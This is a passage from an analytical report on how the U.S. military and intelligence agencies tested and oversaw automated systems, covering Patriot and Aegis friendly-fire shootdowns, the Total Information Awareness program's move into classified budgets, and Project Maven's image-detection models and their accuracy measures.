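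With that improvised safeguard, a single order both prepared a shot and fired it. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the shootdown, according to a December 2004 Washington Post story reprinted by the AI Incident Database.

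### What the investigators found

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and had almost certainly stopped at least eight. But the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. Air defense systems also exchanged so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews trusted the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

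Mistakes are hard to avoid when nearly everything in view is harmless, as it was for Patriot and for the launcher-finding tool on a road full of trucks. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 percent per flight, and the rate per radar observation was far lower, since batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft.

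Army leaders asked Hawley's laboratory for its own assessment. Major General Michael Vane wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of work. Long stretches without trouble make them complacent, and when something goes wrong they notice late and need time to understand the situation again. Training can help by showing crews difficult cases in which the software is wrong, but the Army had mostly drilled them in set procedures until they could join the duty rotation. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

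The 1992 paper supports Hawley's account, though he has an obvious interest in showing that an old warning was right. One of the Army's lead technical investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the department's policies on autonomy, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that operational tests had also revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The test results did not oblige anyone to fix the fault, and the Army neither corrected it nor taught operators about it. Ding also cites a finding by Congress's auditors that the Army had pushed an earlier version of Patriot into production although tests had identified major problems.

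### How the Navy built and controls Aegis

Wayne Meyer, later a rear admiral, ran the Aegis project from 1970 to 1983 with the motto "build a little, test a little, learn a lot." The Navy put an early version of the radar and its computers on a test ship, USS *Norton Sound*, in 1973, ten years before the first Aegis cruiser entered service. Engineers also assembled the combat system at a land site in Moorestown, New Jersey, where they could find faults before shipyards installed it. New Aegis ships go through qualification trials at sea, where their crews fire live missiles at targets. Before a deployment, the Navy certifies the crew as a team.

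Aegis classifies the objects its radar tracks and matches threatening ones with weapons. The commander sets the limits of this automation through "doctrine", which on an Aegis ship means rules the crew enters into the computer. A rule might apply only to fast, low objects that approach from a certain direction and do not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The commander also decides how much the computer does when an object fits the rule. The crew can handle the engagement by hand, or let the computer prepare a shot that a person must fire. In a mode called Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself unless someone stops it. The crew can also block all firing with a switch.

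An Aegis captain can let the computer handle one narrow type of threat, such as a sea-skimming missile moving too fast for people to respond, and leave every other decision to the crew. Patriot commanders in 2003 had no such setting, so they put launchers on standby instead.

### Does culture explain the difference?

Scharre argues that organizational culture matters more here than equipment. Aegis crews learn to treat the automation as their captain's plan, written in advance and open to change, whereas Patriot crews learned to defer to the system. By this account, the Navy comes closer to the high-reliability organizations that researchers found on aircraft carriers. Scharre also presents the Patriot shootdowns as an example of Perrow's normal accidents, and does not claim that good habits can rule out accidents.

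The worst accident involving either system happened on an Aegis ship. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats on merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, but the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship.

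The Patriot crews in Iraq believed incorrect output from their computer, whereas the *Vincennes* crew misread information that Aegis had reported correctly. The *Vincennes* case is therefore weak evidence against Scharre's point about trust in automation, but it counts against any broader claim that Navy training makes Aegis safe. Closer human control would not have saved the airliner, since people already controlled the decision to fire.

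Ding traces both disasters to how the services bought software, and rejects the focus on crews. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had pressed for the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without that number, operators in combat had to work it out themselves by comparing altitudes from different moments. Jaffe recalled that RCA wrote the software requirements and sent them to the Navy, which then held a single meeting of a few hours with the company. By the time crews could train on the system, its basic design was too difficult to change, and Meyer's incremental approach had evidently done little to improve the displays.

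Congressional auditors also found weaknesses in the sea trials. Crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the test threats, partly because other aircraft left the area shortly before each one. Such a test would not show how a crew distinguishes an airliner from a fighter amid civilian traffic. The auditors' report appeared three weeks after the shootdown but drew on earlier interviews, so hindsight had little influence on it.

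Ding's explanation fits both systems, since Patriot's developers also left most user testing until late. It therefore cannot easily explain why one service would do better than the other. Three of Ding's four cases are accidents, so they cannot show how often the same way of buying software produced systems that worked safely.

Aegis might have a better record of avoiding friendly aircraft even if the two services had identical cultures. Ships often operate under emptier skies than those over Kuwait in 2003, and usually alongside the carrier whose aircraft they must recognize. Patriot crews were watching for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to question an identification. Patriot crew members also tend to change jobs before they become fully proficient. Sailors change jobs too, but the Navy certifies them as a crew. A fair comparison of the two records would require a count of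 the friendly aircraft each system tracked while it was free to fire.

### An Aegis ship in crowded air

In December 2024, an Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, faced conditions more like those Patriot had faced in Iraq. It was protecting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Just before midnight GMT on December 21, it fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed within about two plane-lengths of the other jet.

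Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had labeled the two jets "unknown". Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the IFF system and the data link with other units were working. Both had failed repeatedly for weeks, and the strike group had left the IFF faults largely unrepaired, much as NASA had grown used to damaged seals. The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of a mistake.

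TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites this lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", in which crew members speak up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. The Navy removed the captain but redacted the names of others it held responsible.

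These findings suggest that the habits Scharre admires depend on practice, and that a crew can lose them even in the service known for them. They also support Ding's argument, because some of the IFF problems came from Aegis software and affected ships across the fleet. According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

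### Changes to Patriot and the debate in 2026

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. That effectively ended Patriot's part in the invasion, because a ballistic missile could hit before the Air Force gave permission. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

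The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that crews still left their positions too soon. In operational tests of new software, similar incidents still occurred, particularly when events did not follow the script. Testers need simulators to reproduce the main difficulty of 2003, the presence of thousands of friendly aircraft, because they cannot practically fly that many in a test.

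Patriot and Aegis have become standard precedents for newer autonomous weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names both. It describes brittleness, the tendency of software to fail in unfamiliar situations, as a design problem rather than an operator problem, and calls for certifying systems before the government awards a contract. Hawley agrees that the Army should not have blamed its operators, but also found that specialists are better at spotting mismatches between people and machines once a prototype exists. Early certification might catch criteria as broad as those that matched the Tornado, but it would be less likely to reveal that a tired director can confuse two meanings of "ready". Systems would still need to be tested with ordinary crews afterward.

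The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 has an exemption for supervised defensive systems that relies on an operator being able to step in, a safeguard that failed in 2003. The issue has become more pressing since Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A week later, *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (Tucker, 2026) urged the command to learn from earlier programs.

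Friendly fire also brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated the loss as a warning about automated weapons before the cause was clear. Most accounts at the time blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If a pilot fired the missiles, the incident is poor evidence about automated air defense.

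## Total Information Awareness: from a research agency to the intelligence budget

Total Information Awareness (TIA), a program for detecting terrorist plots in large collections of data, changed owners in 2003, whereas Patriot and Aegis stayed with the services that bought them. Congress publicly closed the program but, in the same law, funded some of its work to continue under a classified budget.

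### What the program was for

John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, proposed Total Information Awareness (TIA) a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and hired him to run it. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), Poindexter first planned to classify the program, but making it public helped attract new ideas.

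DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how the finished system would work. Experienced analysts would imagine attacks and list the steps each required, such as buying airline tickets to scout a target, paying for special training or buying bomb materials. Other analysts would search databases for those patterns of transactions, and software would link suspects through shared contacts, places and events. Analysts from several agencies would then meet in online workspaces to develop competing hypotheses and decide what new intelligence could confirm or refute them. Policy staff would estimate which attacks might follow and prepare options for a decision-maker.

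DARPA planned to hand the prototype to other agencies rather than operate the system itself. Meanwhile, those agencies supplied test data that they already held lawfully. DARPA bought the core of the system through three ordinary contracts and one "other transaction" agreement. Integrating the parts cost $10 million in fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, while the office's portfolio of 16 projects came to $137.5 million.

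### How DARPA tested the tools

The tests ran on a classified network with its main site at the Army's Intelligence and Security Command. Nine agencies and commands agreed to take part, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, told Government Executive that it could take a vendor one or two years to get an intelligence agency to accredit a tool, and that the network cut this to a few months. Every three months the team ran an experiment with a specific aim, such as uncovering terrorists' aliases. Analysts used real intelligence and a database of invented terrorist activity. Some looked for connections in interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay, and Popp said that this work gave interrogators valuable leads.

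DARPA had trouble measuring success, because nobody can be certain a plot exists until after the fact. Its researchers relied on four kinds of indirect measure: how much material the tools processed, how they changed analysts' methods, how much time they left analysts to think, and how teams worked together on the network. The examples DARPA gave Congress include documents ingested and patterns discovered, but not plots missed or innocent people flagged. The agency called its first results "very impressive", classified the details, and told Congress that the most significant sign of TIA's potential was the interest of the nine organizations. Wilson's theory predicts that an office will use such measures when it cannot easily observe its results. The office adopted them while the program was still public, so secrecy was not the cause.

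The most informative test of the tools may have taken place outside DARPA. Former officials told Government Executive that NSA researchers tried the tools on their own data, apparently without the knowledge of Poindexter's staff, and one official said the tools crashed under the strain. The account is anonymous, but the NSA had the volume of data that a finished system would face and no stake in DARPA's schedule.

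In May 2003, DARPA was just beginning to study false alarms. The Congressional Research Service offered an example in which a database covers 5,000 terrorists and 995,000 other people, and the software flags 30 percent of each group. Investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists, or one in 200, which is no better than picking names at random. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent instead, investigators would check 11,450 people, and 13 percent of them would be terrorists. DARPA argued that it would check suspects in several ways before flagging anyone. That might have lowered the rate a great deal, but the agency had not yet measured it.

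### How Congress closed the program

Serious oversight began after outsiders complained. In November 2002 the New York Times columnist William Safire called TIA a "far-out Orwellian scenario" and reminded readers of Poindexter's part in the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's staff secretly sold missiles to Iran and sent the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. An appeals court had overturned Poindexter's convictions, but his involvement still made the program easy to attack. Critics could also check official statements against DARPA's public budget. A Pentagon under secretary put TIA's cost for fiscal 2003 at $10 million, counting only the integration work, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center added up the related projects and got $112 million.

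In January 2003 Senator Ron Wyden proposed conditions on TIA, and Congress adopted a version of them in February. The administration had 90 days to report on the program's spending, schedule, likely effectiveness and impact on privacy. Otherwise the program would lose its funding unless the president certified that stopping the research would endanger national security. Agencies also needed permission from Congress to deploy any component or transfer it to another agency, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence aimed at people other than "U.S. persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents). Wyden's original amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), already included that exception.

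In February the Pentagon set up a board of senior officials and a board of outside experts, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee. DARPA delivered its report on May 20 and changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name. In late July the Times revealed that Poindexter's office was studying a market in which analysts could bet on likely attacks. The Pentagon forced him to resign in August.

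Congress ended TIA in September 2003 through section 8131 of the defense spending law for fiscal 2004. The Senate passed the bill 95–0, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The section, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred spending on TIA, its components or any successor anywhere in the government, but exempted a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". Agencies could deploy these tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not U.S. citizens.

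Congress put the description of the exempt program in a classified annex, which accompanies a spending bill and sets out the funding and conditions for secret work. Such an annex lets Congress control a program in detail without revealing it to an enemy. The public could therefore read the ban but not the full description of the exception.

The legislators who negotiated the final text let four projects stay at DARPA and declared that these were not part of TIA. Pentagon auditors later noted that three of the four had originally been part of it.

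### Two reviews that came late

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General published *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on December 12, ten weeks after the law took effect. The auditors did not find that anyone had violated privacy rules. But they thought DARPA should have carried out a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a system will use and protect personal information, even though the law did not require one for intelligence systems. None of the three contracts called for any privacy work. The other transaction agreement included one privacy product from a subcontractor, although the standard privacy clauses in federal contracts do not apply to such agreements. DARPA had also left the department's privacy, policy and legal experts out of the experiments.

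DARPA replied that it had used only lawfully obtained intelligence and synthetic data, and that this was enough protection at the research stage. The auditors answered that development and the transition to real use were happening at the same time. The evidence favors the auditors on this point, since analysts were already using the network on detainee reports. The auditors also found that the under secretary in charge had provided little oversight until Congress and the public raised questions, which is how fire-alarm oversight works. They examined safeguards but did not test whether the tools could find terrorists.

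The outside committee finished its report in 2004, after the program that prompted its work had officially ended. It recommended that the Pentagon get authorization from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence wiretaps, before revealing personal information likely to concern Americans, according to CRA (2004), an association of computing researchers. Nextgov's *Group issues privacy tips* (2004) lists other proposals, including a senior privacy officer and more research on privacy tools.

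### Basketball and Topsail

Reports at the time of the closure mentioned that some of the software would go to other offices. Shane Harris reported in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) that two main parts of it had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at NSA headquarters that mostly served that agency. Harris described what happened to the test network in a longer article that June.

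| Part of TIA | Name after the move | What Harris reported in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype connecting the tools | Basketball | Funded until at least September 2004, later status unclear |
| Genoa II, software for teams of analysts | Topsail | A $3.7 million contract in October 2005, then cancellation under way |
| Test network | Research Development and Experimental Collaboration (RDEC) | Still running, with at least 15 NSA sites by December 2004 |
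| Privacy-protection research | None known | Discontinued |

Documents as well as anonymous sources link TIA to Basketball. Harris obtained an email in which the contractor Hicks & Associates told its partners about a "new sponsor" and the new name. A Pentagon list of agreements for fiscal 2004 describes Basketball as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would warn of threats and help officials make decisions. The inspector general's audit had listed a TIA contract with nearly the same wording in its title.

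Harris wrote that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only". This fairly describes the work, but it does not show that the agencies broke the law. Whether Basketball and Topsail fell within the exemption depends on the secret annex. The documents also did not show that the NSA used the tools in its eavesdropping on people in the United States, although Popp thought this plausible.

The NSA would probably have pursued data mining without the transfer. In September 2002 ARDA had already awarded $64 million in contracts for a similar program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. Former officials described it as a spin-off of Poindexter's work, and at least six contractors worked on both programs. The secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood, quoted in *Bride of "TIA" Lives* (2003), said the program had "proceeded quietly even as TIA imploded", with little publicity and no polarizing figure like Poindexter.

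### What happened to the privacy research

DARPA had planned to spend $13.8 million on privacy protection through fiscal 2005. Researchers at PARC, a laboratory in Palo Alto, were designing a "privacy appliance" to stand between government analysts and a private database. It would block sets of queries that together could identify someone, release names only to authorized users, and keep a log that nobody could alter. The appliance might not have worked. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) notes that protecting two databases separately does not guarantee privacy once someone merges them.

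In February 2006 Harris reported only that the privacy work might have ended or shrunk. By June he reported that ARDA had dropped it, along with the audit trails that would have recorded any abuse by users. Harsha (2006), in *Total Information Awareness*, confirmed that PARC's project had lost its funding. Harsha represented computing researchers who had opposed a ban on the research, so he had a reason to stress the loss. But the National Research Council also attributes the end of PARC's work to the closure.

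It is less clear that the move to ARDA caused this. The law barred TIA's components, and privacy tools do not appear in the public wording of the exemption, so ARDA may have had no money or authority for them. The loss of the audit trails is harder to explain that way, because they would have been a feature of tools that ARDA kept. DARPA had to explain its safeguards to a hostile Congress in a public report. Any questions ARDA faced about audit trails came in closed session, and it could drop the feature without public embarrassment.

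Harsha wanted Congress to keep funding the research but forbid deployment until researchers had solved the privacy problems. Jim Harper, of the privacy group Privacilla.org, defended early cancellation, arguing that government programs become too hard to end once they are big, but this reasoning holds only if canceling a program actually ends it.

### Oversight after the move

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the department's inspector general still had jurisdiction. But the money now came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, whose budget was classified. The intelligence committees became the main overseers, as is usual for Title 50 activities. DARPA had given Congress public budgets for the main components and milestones for most of them. After the move, the public record of the transferred work was little more than a contract announcement, an entry in a list of agreements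 and what Harris's sources gave him.

Harris's documents show that ARDA kept the network's schedule of experiments, but they do not show what the experiments found. The National Research Council knew of no published results from any evaluation of TIA, and could not say whether classified tests had taken place. The independence of the later testing is also doubtful. ARDA and SAIC jointly ran the center that tested Basketball, and SAIC, a large contractor, owned the company building the system. The center's staff may have been good at finding faults, but an operational test agency would have had less stake in the outcome.

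There is a good case for keeping such work secret. Terrorists who know which transactions an agency looks for can avoid them, and test results based on real intelligence can reveal its sources. The House and Senate intelligence committees can examine these details in closed session, and other members of Congress can see some of them. In a debate recorded in the Congressional Record (2003), a supporter of that year's intelligence bill urged concerned House members to read its classified schedule of spending at the committee's office. But those members would have to know what to look for, and they could not show the schedule to an outside statistician or a privacy group.

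Secret oversight can be thorough and leave no public trace for years. In December 2004 the same Department of Defense inspector general completed *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*, a Top Secret audit of two NSA data systems that became public only after a freedom-of-information request. A similar audit of Basketball or Topsail could exist. Section 8131 limited deployment of the exempt tools, so the National Research Council's conclusion that the closure freed Pentagon data mining from its earlier legal restrictions also goes too far, at least for those tools. But outsiders could no longer check whether agencies obeyed the limits.

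In February 2006 Wyden, by then a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked at a public hearing whether Poindexter's projects had continued elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA during the transfer, replied, "I'd like to answer in closed session." This suggests that the committee had not kept all its members informed, though Wyden may have known the answer and asked in order to get it on the public record.

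This case only loosely fits the prediction that secret programs are corrected less until a leak exposes them. No public correction of the transferred projects is known from before Harris's first article, but the Air Force laboratory that managed Topsail's contracts told him the project was already being canceled for lack of funds. The laboratory did not explain who had withheld the money. It could have been a committee in closed session.

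## Project Maven's image-recognition software: from Pentagon staff project to NGA

Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images, also moved from a defense office into an intelligence agency. Unlike Total Information Awareness, it kept its name and survived its public controversy. A team on the Pentagon staff ran it from 2017, and NGA took over its imagery work in January 2023. The models that detect objects are separate from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir map software that later displayed their results.

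### A small team with a short deadline

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created the Project Maven team on April 26, 2017. In his memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told it to help the analysts who watched drone video for the war against ISIS. The team was to organize the labeling of video, buy or develop algorithms, find computers to run them, and fit them into existing programs in "90-day sprints". The under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the project, with a steering group from the Joint Staff, the services and the general counsel's office. The team reported to the deputy secretary every month. It had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

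The memo gave DOT&E no role in the project, though the office received a copy. It did not require algorithms to pass any test before troops used them. Its stated concern was that the department needed to move "much faster".

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, told a 2017 conference that "you don't buy AI like you buy ammunition". In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said that rapid acquisition authorities gave the team about 36 months to learn how to buy it. Cukor wanted models that could recognize 38 classes of objects, and hoped each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not select targets "any time soon". But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of *Project Maven* (2026), told The Wire China that some of the founders had targeting in mind from the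 start.

### Label, train, field, retrain

To train an image detector, people draw boxes around the trucks, buildings or people in thousands of images and label each one. Software compares the model's predictions with these labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. Developers then test the model on labeled images not used in training. Once troops use it, the team collects its mistakes, labels those images and trains a new version. Maven's contractors produced an improved algorithm every six months, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022).

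Labels are used to test a model as well as to train it, so a careless labeler can both teach the model an error and hide it from the testers. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the military services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then hired a series of companies, with mixed results. Several years of old drone video turned out to be unusable, and the team had to persuade other military offices to let it collect new footage. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that when the team later wanted to detect submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol planes were wiped after every mission. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labeled images, according to the same review.

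The team fielded its first algorithms in December 2017, eight months after the memo. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor helped them find uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of the software's detections were wrong. Early models labeled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people.

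This was a rough operational test, in which ordinary users tried the software on a real mission and were free to reject it. The risk was modest as long as analysts kept watching the video themselves, but it would grow if commanders assigned fewer analysts because they expected the software to help. In C4ISRNET's *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon's signature AI scheme* (2022), Mark Munsell, an NGA official who worked with Maven from the beginning, described the cycle as developing a model, testing it, seeing "what the customers like" and starting again. Customers notice false alerts, but they are much less likely to learn of objects that both they and the model missed.

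### Precision, recall and the choice of threshold

The launcher-finding tool in the earlier example found 95 percent of the launchers, but on an ordinary road only about a third of its alerts were right. Engineers call the first figure recall and the second precision:

*recall* = correct alerts / all real targets

*precision* = correct alerts / all alerts

A detector gives each object a score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. In another invented example, a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are tanks.

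| Threshold | Tanks flagged | Tanks missed | Other objects flagged | Other objects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 10 | 570 | 9,230 |
| High | 114 | 86 | 6 | 9,794 |

At the low threshold, recall is 190/200, or 95 percent, and precision is 190/760, or 25 percent. At the high threshold, the same model has 57 percent recall and 95 percent precision. Overall accuracy, the share of all objects sorted correctly, is a poor guide here because a detector that never raised an alert would score 98 percent, while the model scores 94.2 percent at the low threshold.

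The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the user. Suppose a missed tank costs *M* and a false alert costs *F*. If *q* is the probability that an object is a tank, an alert is worthwhile when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

An analyst searching hours of video loses a few seconds to a false alert but may never look again at a scene with a missed tank. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 19, the analyst wants an alert for anything with more than a 5 percent chance of being a tank. A commander choosing what to bomb might kill a truck full of civilians because of a false alert, while a missed tank may turn up again tomorrow. With *F* = 19 and *M* = 1, the threshold is 95 percent. Using the numbers in the table, the analyst's harm from mistakes totals 760 units at the low threshold and 1,640 at the high one. For the commander, the total is 10,840 at the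 low threshold and 200 at the high one.

The harm these errors cause changes with the situation, and a commander whose troops are under fire may accept more false alerts. A model's scores are also not reliable probabilities. A detector trained on desert images can produce scores just as high in the snow and be wrong far more often.

A commander can still use a detector with a low threshold if somebody carefully checks each alert, but one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept," as Kraus recounts from Manson's book. A test showing that Maven is a good search tool therefore cannot establish that its alerts are fit for targeting, even if the model is the same for both uses.

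### What the published figures measure

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and about 30 percent in snow. Manson's book and later interviews and reviews added other figures, but they do not all measure the same thing.

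| Setting | Reported result | Closest measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Precision, below 50 percent | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70 percent success, then 30 percent | Unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30 percent | Probably recall | The Wire China |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | People 84 percent, algorithms about 60, about 30 in snow | Probably recall | Bloomberg |
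| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometer | False alerts by area | *Point, click, destroy* |

All these figures describe past versions of the software, since each retraining produces a different model. They are most useful for showing how much performance depends on the setting. In the Philippines, people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and could not recognize tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not assess damage after a strike.

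At ten wrong detections per square kilometer, a search of 1,000 square kilometers would produce 10,000 of them. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to check them all. If the area held 100 tanks and the model found every one, its precision would still be only about 1 percent.

Members of the team struggled to judge whether the algorithms were better than people, partly because nobody had measured how well people did the job. They also thought the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than people can. By Bloomberg's figures, soldiers do better than the algorithms when they have time to look at an image, but much imagery would go unexamined without the algorithms. Maven was also faster in at least one case. Shortly before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and when the team later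 ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. This single case does not show how often Maven would have missed a shepherd.

For Ukraine, the team cut the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen, collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had vendors retrain the models. Detection scores began to recover. Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

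More recent evidence is less precise. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's page on its AI work, lists improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among Maven's successes, but gives no score.

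Officials have been more open about use. MeriTalk (2025) reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, across more than 35 software tools. Wilson's theory predicts that managers will track this kind of measure, but the public figures may only reflect what they are willing to release. The inspector general found that the original team regularly checked the algorithms' performance during each round of fielding and testing, which counts against the strongest version of the prediction.

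### Oversight after Google's withdrawal

In 2018 Google employees protested after discovering that the company was working on Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The public learned more about Maven because of the protest, which worked as what McCubbins and Schwartz called a fire alarm, though it was raised by people building the system rather than people it might harm.

Kraus writes that Maven became exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests not long after the controversy, and that its budget is classified. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, because the department would have had other reasons to hide the strengths and weaknesses of a tool it used in combat. Technology companies also set up separate divisions for government work and hired veterans for them, so fewer people who were likely to object worked near such projects. After Google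 left, another company, Xnor.ai, kept Google's algorithms running until Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 and ended the work.

The inspector general still had access to Maven. The office completed a first evaluation, which is classified, in November 2019 and published a redacted version of its second in January 2022. The second covered five awards made between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The Army's contracting command handled the purchases, but Maven's chief was the technical monitor for all five awards, so the person in charge of fielding the algorithms also checked whether the contractors had met the technical requirements.

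DoD OIG concluded that the team had monitored the contracts properly. The team's staff spoke with contractors daily, held long weekly meetings and reviewed each line of research. But the team had not written down its metrics and procedures, which went beyond what the contracts required. The evaluators warned that this knowledge could be lost when people left or the project moved. The team responded with a standard operating procedure, a description of responsibilities and an acquisition guide, and DoD OIG closed the related recommendation.

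The review examined whether officials had followed the rules in managing the contracts, not whether the models were accurate enough for their missions. It still shows one benefit of moving a program. The same few people could run Maven without written procedures, but the approaching transfer gave them a reason to record how they judged a model. The next owner could then compare their standard with its own.

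### The division of 2022

Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, announced in April 2022 that the agency would take charge of Maven's imagery work, including the labeled data, the algorithms, the test and evaluation capabilities, and the platform that ran them. DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration* reports that most of the program was split between NGA and the new central AI office, CDAO, with some duties going to the under secretary for intelligence.

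The plan depended on the fiscal 2023 budget, which Congress had not passed when the fiscal year began in October 2022. Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, which held spending at the previous level and provided no money for the move. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, quotes CDAO's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, calling the resolution "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition" of CDAO's share. NGA says it took responsibility for the imagery work in January 2023.

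Under this arrangement, one agency both developed the models and held the tools for testing them. Dividing the program also made the whole process harder to test. NGA could count the vehicles a model missed and the alerts it got wrong. But testers would need the model, the display software and a trained crew together to learn how many wrong alerts an officer would approve, and these now belonged to different organizations. Sharp's announcement did not specify who would run that test.

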